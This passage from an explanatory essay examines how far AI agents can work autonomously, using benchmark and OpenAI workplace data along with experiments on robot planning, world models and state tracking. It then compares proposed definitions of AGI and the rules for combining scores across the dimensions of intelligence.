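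The best agent at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the increase isn't due to the models alone. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5 and may well score higher.

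An agent can finish one of these projects without help and still fail it. For example, it may deliver an animation no client would pay for because it can't see that the movement looks wrong. A low automation rate therefore partly reflects weak visual and audio skills, not just an inability to keep working. The index is a good test of whether a client can leave a whole project to an agent, but it gives little information about why an agent fails.

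### How often people step in

Companies also have records of agents doing ordinary work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers still had to help them with long tasks. Over the six months before the September report, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

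OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded without such help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A constant failure rate doesn't fit these figures either. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. One possible reason is that researchers give agents only the long tasks that suit them and do the rest themselves.

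The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

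Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. Naam calculates that extending the benchmark trend would give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work.

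Part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR's testers are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, whereas a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. Naam cites an estimate that someone with that familiarity may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing METR's 27 hours by ten gives 2.7 hours, which is close to what OpenAI's data imply at 50%. A tenfold difference doesn't explain the gap at 80%, so Naam's criticism is strongest for work where reliability matters most. Mythos Preview's four hours on METR's tasks is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and newer models have presumably improved on it.

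OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company evaluated its own product, and its September report used an AI classifier to judge success. People may also step in when the agent would have recovered without them. But these problems are unlikely to hide a tenfold difference, and the agents were doing work that people wanted done.

### Why checkable tasks flatter models

An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, so most of its mistakes only waste time. Planning a research project produces no such message, so the agent may not discover for weeks, or ever, that the question was a poor one.

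Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore tests the kind of work that developers have been best able to train systems to do.

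Automatic scoring can also overrate agents' work, since a program may pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to build on. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score, the agents scored substantially lower. In the original study, they had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

A task can be easy to check and still be hard to do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can verify a result by timing the training run, but after 82 improvements, finding another takes ingenuity. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models a highly optimised version to improve, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude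 Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

METR uses such results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below this budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The cost of human progress is very uncertain, and all six models are now out of date, but the pattern fits the time horizon data, with agents offering good value on small improvements and falling behind as the work gets harder.

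### Research judgement

A system that does research alone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

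The agents' ideas for the NanoGPT speedrun were better received. According to The Decoder, the project's maintainer thought about 70% of them could in principle be integrated, though many weren't very original. The speedrun already had a goal, and timing a run could show whether an idea worked, whereas a model that designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring.

OpenAI's researchers make most such decisions themselves. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their agents' output, and people continued to set the research priorities. This may be partly because agents aren't allowed to make more of these decisions, and researchers who never delegate them can't learn how well an agent would make them. But TechRadar reports that AI systems still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, so limited ability is probably part of the reason too.

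## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

OpenAI's agents improved at many things at once during 2026, so the company's records can't show whether better judgement alone would let them finish longer tasks. To find out, a researcher has to change one ability, keep the others fixed and measure again. The PAIR study did this by giving household robots either perfect plans or a perfect body. Other experiments make similar changes to planning and world models.

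### Adding a planner to a fixed robot policy

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra supervise the robot policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 without changing the policy's parameters. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, gives the policy the full instruction and runs it. About every eight seconds of simulated time, Astra uses the robot's cameras to check progress on the current step. If the robot is stuck or has the wrong object, Astra rewords the instruction. It can also move the arm briefly with its own code, usually after two failed attempts, before returning control to the policy.

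The researchers ran 50 simulated household tasks in four scenes each, with and without Astra. Each scene started from the same simulator state and had the same time limit in both conditions. As a control, they also ran the policy with a program that only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

| Type of task | Policy alone | Instruction repeated | With Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar single actions | 59 of 72 (82%) | 56 of 72 (78%) | 62 of 72 (86%) |
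| Familiar composite tasks | 35 of 64 (55%) | 33 of 64 (52%) | 45 of 64 (70%) |
| Unfamiliar composite tasks | 21 of 64 (33%) | 24 of 64 (38%) | 34 of 64 (53%) |

Astra added four percentage points on single actions but 20 on unfamiliar composite tasks. The policy evidently had many of the necessary motor skills but didn't always use them on the right object or in the right order. For example, when told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it started stirring while one piece was still on the counter. In an audit of earlier runs, Shen and colleagues estimated that such errors caused 43% of the policy's failures.

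Astra could also move the arm, so the experiment changed more than planning. Astra moved the arm in 15 of the 37 scenes that the robot completed only with Astra's help. In another 12, it only reworded the instruction, and repeating the original instruction was enough in three of those. The other nine of those 12 scenes are the clearest evidence that better decisions alone can improve the results of a fixed set of motor skills.

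Planning could also make up for unreliable movement, but much less for a missing skill. Astra rescued 22 of 40 physical failures on tasks that the policy had completed in other trials, where another attempt might work, but only two of ten on tasks that the policy had never been seen to complete. Across a shared set of 50 scenes, it rescued six of 20 failures by Xiaomi's policy but only 18 of 141 by four weaker policies. A good planner therefore seems to help most when the robot can already carry out the steps, though the researchers also developed the system with Xiaomi's policy, which may have given that policy an advantage.

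Planning and control are harder to separate inside one network. Many robot policies start from a vision-language model, and *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that the model's general ability poorly predicts how well the resulting policy controls a robot. Improving the model on specific embodied skills didn't reliably improve control either. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training a small model on both robot data and reasoning data partly restored its spatial understanding, but its planning score fell from 33.4 to 32.0. This small drop gives no evidence that learning to control a robot improves planning.

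### A perfect simulator as an optional tool

If poor predictions were the main obstacle to planning, a perfect world model should help a lot. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this by giving agents an exact copy of their environment. An agent could try a move in the copy, see the true result and then decide what to do in the real environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating to a target, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and Sokoban. Nine models attempted them without the simulator and again with the option of using it. The table shows five of the nine:

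| Model | Share of tasks where it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5 went from solving 77% of the lake puzzles to 89%, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but these rates appear to come from only 64 puzzles of each kind, so it would have solved eight more lake puzzles and five more in Sokoban. Requiring models to use the simulator lowered average scores on every task.

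The agents often went in loops or kept replanning without making progress. Those that called the simulator more often also succeeded less, though this may be because hard puzzles prompt more calls. A simulator shows what a particular move would do, but the agent still has to choose which moves to try, compare the results and stop in time. A classical search program could do this with the same simulator. The result is compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that competence requires a model, not that a model is enough for competence.

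Huang and colleagues tested the parts of planning separately and found a similar gap inside language models. A simple program that read the models' internal states was 66% accurate at judging whether a proposed answer was valid, while the models' stated judgements were only 50% accurate. The models therefore contained information about validity that they didn't use in their judgements.

The failure to use a simulator may be specific to older models and to this way of offering the tool. All nine models are out of date, and Astra has since written its own programs to find routes in ARC-AGI-3 games. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* gives the agent selected predictions after the agent drafts an action. The predictions changed only 5.3% to 16.7% of the drafts, but the system had the highest success rate of the world-model methods compared. The survey *Agentic World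 Modeling* (2026) describes MCP-Cosmos, a system that improved agents' use of software tools by simulating each call first. A harness can therefore supply some of the judgement that the agents in Qian and colleagues' study lacked.

### Teaching robot world models to expect failure

A simulator that always predicted success would be useless for choosing actions, and learned robot world models come close to doing that. One model, adapted to a cup-moving task using only successful demonstrations, predicted something close to success for 65 of 71 action sequences that had actually failed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this without changing the networks' design or training objective. They took successful demonstrations, altered the robot's actions partway through, for example by making it release an object too early, and ran the altered versions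 to see which failed. They then trained the models further on the results.

The researchers measured three effects on a model that controls a simulated kitchen robot. Sensitivity is how much the predicted value of a sequence falls when its actions are changed. Failure detection is how often the model ranks a successful attempt above a failed one; random guessing would score 0.5. Task success combines 30 attempts at opening a drawer with 30 at closing a pair of doors.

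| Training | Sensitivity | Failure detection | Tasks completed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.017 | 0.63 | 58 |
| Altered grasping | 0.067 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Altered grasping, without learning the failed actions | 0.031 | 0.66 | 50 |
| Altered grasping, drawers and doors | 0.030 | 0.84 | 51 |

The last three models had the same 5,000 steps of extra training. The most sensitive one did worst on the tasks, and the one that detected failure best still did worse on them than the released model. One reason is that the same network predicts outcomes and chooses the robot's actions, so training on failures also taught it to imitate the failed actions. When the researchers removed this imitation from the training, completed tasks rose from 40 to 50. The experiment therefore changed control as well as prediction, and the remaining gap could have other causes.

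A world model can predict success less often without becoming more useful. On another set of simulated tasks, the retrained model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failed attempts, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones. The improvement was more convincing on a real robot arm, where failure detection was 0.90, compared with 0.67 for a model that had extra training on successes alone. But Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit when they used a retrained model's predictions to choose between candidate actions, so they have not shown that better prediction improves control.

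### When an agent loses track of its surroundings

A planner also needs to know the current state of the world. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents move objects between containers, navigate locked rooms and run chains of software tools. After every step, the agent updated a written record of the situation and based its next action on it, so the researchers could compare the record with the true state. They varied how many facts the agent had to track, from five to 40, and how many conditions each action depended on. They kept the harness, the number of available actions and the limit of 40 steps fixed.

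In the object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five facts and never with 20 or more. In a finer test with one condition per action, its success dropped at about 14 facts. Other models showed the same kind of drop at different points, from about 10 facts for Llama-3 70B to 19 for GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o dropped at about 16, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily track more facts.

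In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the drop, the record became mostly wrong before the first impossible action. In most of the others, both happened at the same step, and the impossible action came first in at most 3% of failed runs. The record typically became mostly wrong two steps before the impossible action. In Haiku's object puzzles, the record's average accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 39% at the step when it occurred.

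This order suggests that bad records cause bad actions but doesn't prove it, because adding facts makes it harder both to remember the situation and to choose an action. A better test is to correct the record and leave the choice to the agent. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) did this in three simple games, mostly with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The value of knowing the correct state depended on the game and the model. Being told the next step of an optimal plan helped consistently, which is unsurprising because it removes most of the planning. So losing track of the state probably explains some planning failures, but correcting the record isn't always enough to prevent them.

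### Which predictions help decisions

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests three prediction skills separately in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, research and fight. Models forecast quantities and events, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive a rival is, and predict the effects of an outside change, such as the destruction of a city. Models that were good at one skill were not always good at another. GLM-5.3 was the best of 11 models at forecasting quantities but no better than chance at ranking rivals' traits. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at ranking traits but worse than GLM-5.3 at forecasting quantities.

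The researchers kept the player fixed and changed its adviser to see which skills help decisions. The player, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, revised a plan after receiving advice from one of four models, then carried it out for 20 turns. The researchers tested this in 36 worlds and ran each plan four times. The gain is the difference in game points between plans revised with advice and plans the player revised alone. The skill scores run from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for an estimated ceiling.

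| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.7 |

The best forecaster gave the least useful advice, and the four advisers rank in the same order by gain as by score for hidden facts. Such a match would occur by chance one time in 24 for a given skill, and about one time in eight for at least one of three unrelated skills. Each gain is small enough that the true value could be zero, though Opus's lead over Kimi is statistically clearer (1.94 points, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54). Sol had the largest gain despite the lowest overall score for predicting the effects of changes, a skill that Li and colleagues also think matters. Changing the adviser changes the strategy and writing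 as well as the predictions, so the experiment can't isolate one skill.

One game shows how an adviser can help without forecasting well. The player had given up two cities because a calculator put their chance of falling at 100%. Opus pointed out that the 100% applied only if an enemy attacked, and advised spending the remaining gold on a defender for a third city. The revised plan kept 3.75 cities on average instead of 1.75, although Opus's forecast for the original plan was far too optimistic. The researchers picked this game afterwards because the advice had worked, and they also describe one in which Sol's caution lost eight points.

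### Separate abilities that still depend on each other

Planning and motor skill are the most clearly separable pair, because Astra's rewording changed what the robot tried to do without changing its policy. But scores on tasks that need both still rise and fall with each.

World modelling and planning depend on each other less evenly. Planning needs an accurate record of the current state, because an agent acting on a wrong one soon attempts impossible moves. But giving agents a perfect simulator didn't make most of them plan better. Parts of world modelling can also change separately, since failure detection improved most in a robot model whose sensitivity rose only modestly.

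These experiments provide little evidence about the other dimensions. None of them changed sample efficiency or robustness while holding the rest fixed, and the robots and game players acted autonomously over minutes or turns rather than days of work.

The effect sizes probably don't generalise beyond the systems tested. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the supervisor instead of Astra, the Xiaomi robot completed 24 of the 64 unfamiliar composite tasks, no more than when a program just repeated the instruction. Sol also used a lower reasoning setting, so the difference from Astra isn't due to the choice of model alone. The finding most likely to generalise is that improving one component helps only if the rest of the system can use the improvement.

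## How claims of general intelligence combine the dimensions

After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Astra had mastered unfamiliar games but failed at most tasks with robot arms, so whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on whether success at the games can make up for failure with the robot arms. Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent needs a rule for combining such results, even if they never state it.

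Short definitions often imply the rule for combining dimensions in a word or two. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares several. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's definition requires an AI to match people at "nearly all" cognitive tasks, which allows few gaps. OpenAI's requires it to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a system could be bad at anything that nobody pays for and still qualify.

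### One number for all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wrote their rule as a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a coin-guessing game. The score of an agent π is

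Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could get some reward in almost every environment.

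Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, these weights lose their main justification, but equal weights can't replace them because the sum covers infinitely many environments.

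The formula also cannot be calculated, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by testing agents in randomly generated programs, written in a language with eight symbols. Choosing symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sample already favours simple environments. Some programs never finish, and no method can always identify these in advance, so they discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round.

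The choice of programming language can change the results. Legg and Veness explain that a language built around lists makes list problems more common, while one with three-dimensional space and simple physics would make the test more like the real world. The language therefore affects how much embodiment counts.

The formula covers several of the seven dimensions indirectly. A slow learner misses rewards, and an agent that can't plan misses rewards that require a temporary sacrifice. But the formula hardly penalizes rare weaknesses. The program that beats KataGo would need a very long description, so losing to it would barely lower KataGo's score.

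### Three profiles based on people

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis. Their ten domains are worth 10 points each:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
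|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These totals are out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer models on the project's website. Astra and Fable 5.2 would almost certainly score higher, at least on reasoning.

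Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a three-stage procedure. Researchers test a system on private tasks for each of ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and several faculties still lacked good tests. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

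One proposal compares a system with people on ten faculties but doesn't add the results together. It holds that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, so the result depends on the system's weakest faculty. Most people would not meet this standard themselves. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to rise together, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half.

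The OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Two of the nine indicators, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern physical tasks. The others are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (combined with critical thinking), and a single indicator for knowledge, learning and memory. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, level 1 on each scale means very basic ability and level 5 means full human capacity. The OECD placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3, but it does not combine the indicators into a total score.

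The three approaches cover the seven dimensions unevenly:

| Dimension | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | No separate test | Partly, as forming general concepts | No separate indicator |
| Sample efficiency | Storing new information, but not how much data it takes | Several kinds of learning, but not the data used in training | No separate indicator |
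| Robustness | A check for memorised answers | A source of measurement uncertainty | A condition for reaching each level |
| Planning | One of five parts of reasoning | One of the executive functions | No separate indicator |
| World modelling | Partly, as spotting implausible events in videos | Partly, as knowledge of causes and physics | No separate indicator |
| Embodiment | Left out, apart from moving a mouse pointer | Motor control, a part of generation | Manipulation and robotic intelligence |
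| Autonomy | Left out | Left to tests of real workflows | No separate indicator |

None of the three gives sample efficiency its own score, so two systems could have the same profile even if one needed a thousand times as much data. Chollet's definition, which divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, is the main exception among proposed measures.

The gaps probably come partly from the human tests. Factor analysis of human scores misses abilities that nearly every adult has, such as picking up a cup or giving the same answer to an easy question five times in a row, and a machine may lack these abilities.

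Hendrycks and colleagues left out embodiment because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16. Their aim is reasonable, but the mind is hard to separate from its sensors and motors. For example, language models got lost steering a robot through an office corridor even though other software controlled the walking.

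### Which of two systems is better?

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on six dimensions and 0.1 on embodiment, while system B scores 0.7 on all seven.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean (the seventh root of the product) | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Number of dimensions at 0.8 or above | 6 | 0 |

The mean is reasonable when each task needs one ability and the tasks are spread evenly over the dimensions, because it is then the expected score on a random task. If the owner can also have someone else do the robot tasks, A is better than its mean suggests.

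The geometric mean suits jobs that need every ability. If each score is the chance of getting through one stage of a seven-stage job, and the stages are independent, A finishes 0.9⁶ × 0.1 = 5.3% of jobs and B finishes 0.7⁷ = 8.2%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as this product. It is also less sensitive to the choice of units. Measuring a time horizon in minutes instead of hours multiplies every system's score on that dimension by 60, which can change which system has the higher arithmetic mean but not which has the higher geometric mean.

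Scoring a system by its weakest dimension makes sense if failure at any one thing is unacceptable, or if the claim is that the system can match people at everything. But it measures progress poorly, because the system could improve greatly on the other six dimensions without its score changing.

Another common method is to count how many tests a system passes. AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. When two systems are compared this way, the pass mark can change which one ranks higher. System A passes more dimensions than system B at a pass mark of 0.8, but at 0.6 B passes all seven and A still passes six.

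The list of dimensions matters as much as the rule for combining them. If a researcher splits embodiment into manipulation and robotic intelligence, as the OECD does, and A scores 0.1 on both, A's mean falls to 5.6/8 = 0.70, the same as B's. Real averages show the same problem. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on an Artificial Analysis index. But Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

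### GPT-5 under different rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean lets GPT-5's knowledge make up for its lack of long-term memory. He puts the usual averages into one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score on each domain. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, and it approaches the minimum score as p falls further. In the example above, A and B tie at a p of about 0.24.

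Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above the published total), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. To avoid choosing a single p, he averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. The 16% depends on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. His result matches a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a floor of 1% would have given about 39%. If GPT-5 had scored 30% on storing memories, its geometric mean would have been about 55%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 58% to 61%. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to scores near zero, which are also the least informative, since a zero may only mean that a test was too hard to detect a weak ability.

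Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the 24% figure and the ARC-AGI-2 results measure different things and could easily be similar by chance. Fourati's argument that one failing ability can hold back the rest doesn't depend on this comparison.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept that argument. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

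### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that generality and level of ability are separate. Early language models were general even though they were not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Predicting text requires knowledge of almost everything people write about, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks it wasn't trained for.

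On this view, generality requires some ability at many things but not excellence at any of them. The same standard applies to people, since someone who can't draw or use their hands is still generally intelligent. Astra's success in games that came without instructions makes the case for its generality stronger than it was for early models.

The weak point is the standard for "some ability". A model can attempt nearly any request without being able to do it well. The base model that solved 0.04% of Countdown problems after mathematics training is an example. Agüera y Arcas also believes that, unlike in people, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in these models. The study that found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models counts against this, though arithmetic is only a small part of reasoning.

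Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has a different reason for suggesting that some models have reached a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she notes that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. This is evidence of depth in one field but little evidence of breadth. *Pathways to AGI* also warns that companies tend to define AGI in ways that match the strengths of their own products.

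Evidence that a system is general also has to come from that system alone. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. Combining the best results of several models would overstate what any one of them can do.

### The case that missing abilities disqualify a system

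Todd thinks the human level is the natural place to draw the line because once AI reaches it, companies can add workers by adding computers, which could speed up economic growth and research enormously. Until then, a person has to supply any ability that a job requires and the system lacks, so the system remains a tool. If this is why people care about AGI, a serious gap in one ability matters more than superhuman scores on many others.

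When Todd wrote in early 2026, the gaps included projects lasting more than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with people who try to cheat, and learning from long experience. Some of these gaps are probably smaller now. But Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees on any task, which still supports the basic argument.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also believes that AGI has not arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October he expected it within two or three years. In April he had named continual learning, memory and consistency among the unsolved problems. The AI researcher Joscha Bach considers sample efficiency the missing ability. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less.

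Some defenders of current models reply that the intelligence is already there and only needs the right harness. Todd answers that AGI doesn't exist until someone builds that harness. This is fair, but it means that new software around a model could suddenly make it AGI without any change to the model itself.

A harder problem is choosing which people to compare machines with. A reader replied to Todd that an expert with mathematical software is far more capable than the same expert with a pencil, so "human level" depends on the tools allowed. Burnell and colleagues address this by giving people the same tools as the machine. Todd prefers to compare machines with skilled workers rather than the average person, because employers hire specialists. That standard is much harder to meet, since no single person is skilled at every job.

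*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) classifies each limitation by whether developers can fix it with current methods or it is built into those methods. Either kind rules out AGI today, but only the second would be a reason to expect that larger models of the same type will never reach it.

### The case for measuring only breadth

Dhar and colleagues would drop the question of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do many things (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent them (stability), and that a real trait called intelligence explains success (realism). They defend only generality. In their example, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first tests only handball and badminton and gets a robot that fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the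 three sports need incompatible designs. The third simply trains for all three sports and succeeds. Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, so the example illustrates their view but isn't evidence for it.

Critics' best argument against treating general intelligence as a hidden trait is that it doesn't improve our predictions if we already know how often a system succeeds at each kind of task and level of difficulty. Scores on different tasks can also rise together just because the tasks overlap.

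They start from expected performance, which is the average score over all the tasks a system might face. Since an average hides where the failures are, they add a measure of how success is spread over difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, generality = 1/S

ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing harder, while another solves half of everything up to 12. If tasks are equally common at every difficulty, both have the same average. The first has a generality of 0.24 and the second 0.12, which reflects how much more predictable the first is.

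But a third system that solves everything up to 12 gets only 0.08, although it can do everything the other two can. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems with similar averages. If the test includes no robot tasks, a lack of physical skills doesn't lower a system's score. How much embodiment counts thus depends on the tester's choice of tasks, just as it depends on the choice of programming language in Legg and Hutter's measure.

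### The case against human-shaped categories

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how test scores vary among people, and machine abilities may not divide in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says it is an open question whether a human test adapted for machines measures the same property in them. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory, but a language model can copy the list from its prompt, so the same result is much weaker evidence of good working memory in the model.

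A profile with only human categories also leaves out some machine abilities, however useful they are. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. Language models take in text without seeing or hearing it.

The choice of categories makes a large difference to how a model's memory is judged. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model relies on a very long prompt to make up for not storing memories, and they expect this to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues score what a system achieves, regardless of how, so a model that remembers by keeping good notes would get credit. Their approach has held up better so far, since Fable 5.2 coordinated an eight-day software project without human-like memory, though this doesn't show that notes would be enough for a job that lasts years.

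Human categories are most useful for comparing machines with workers, because employers designed most jobs around what people can do. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes an OECD index of the gap between current AI and the requirements of each occupation, covering all nine OECD indicators. OECD (2026) finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. In this index, the occupation determines how much each ability counts, so a system like A could be ready for one job and useless for another without anyone having to decide whether it is generally intelligent.
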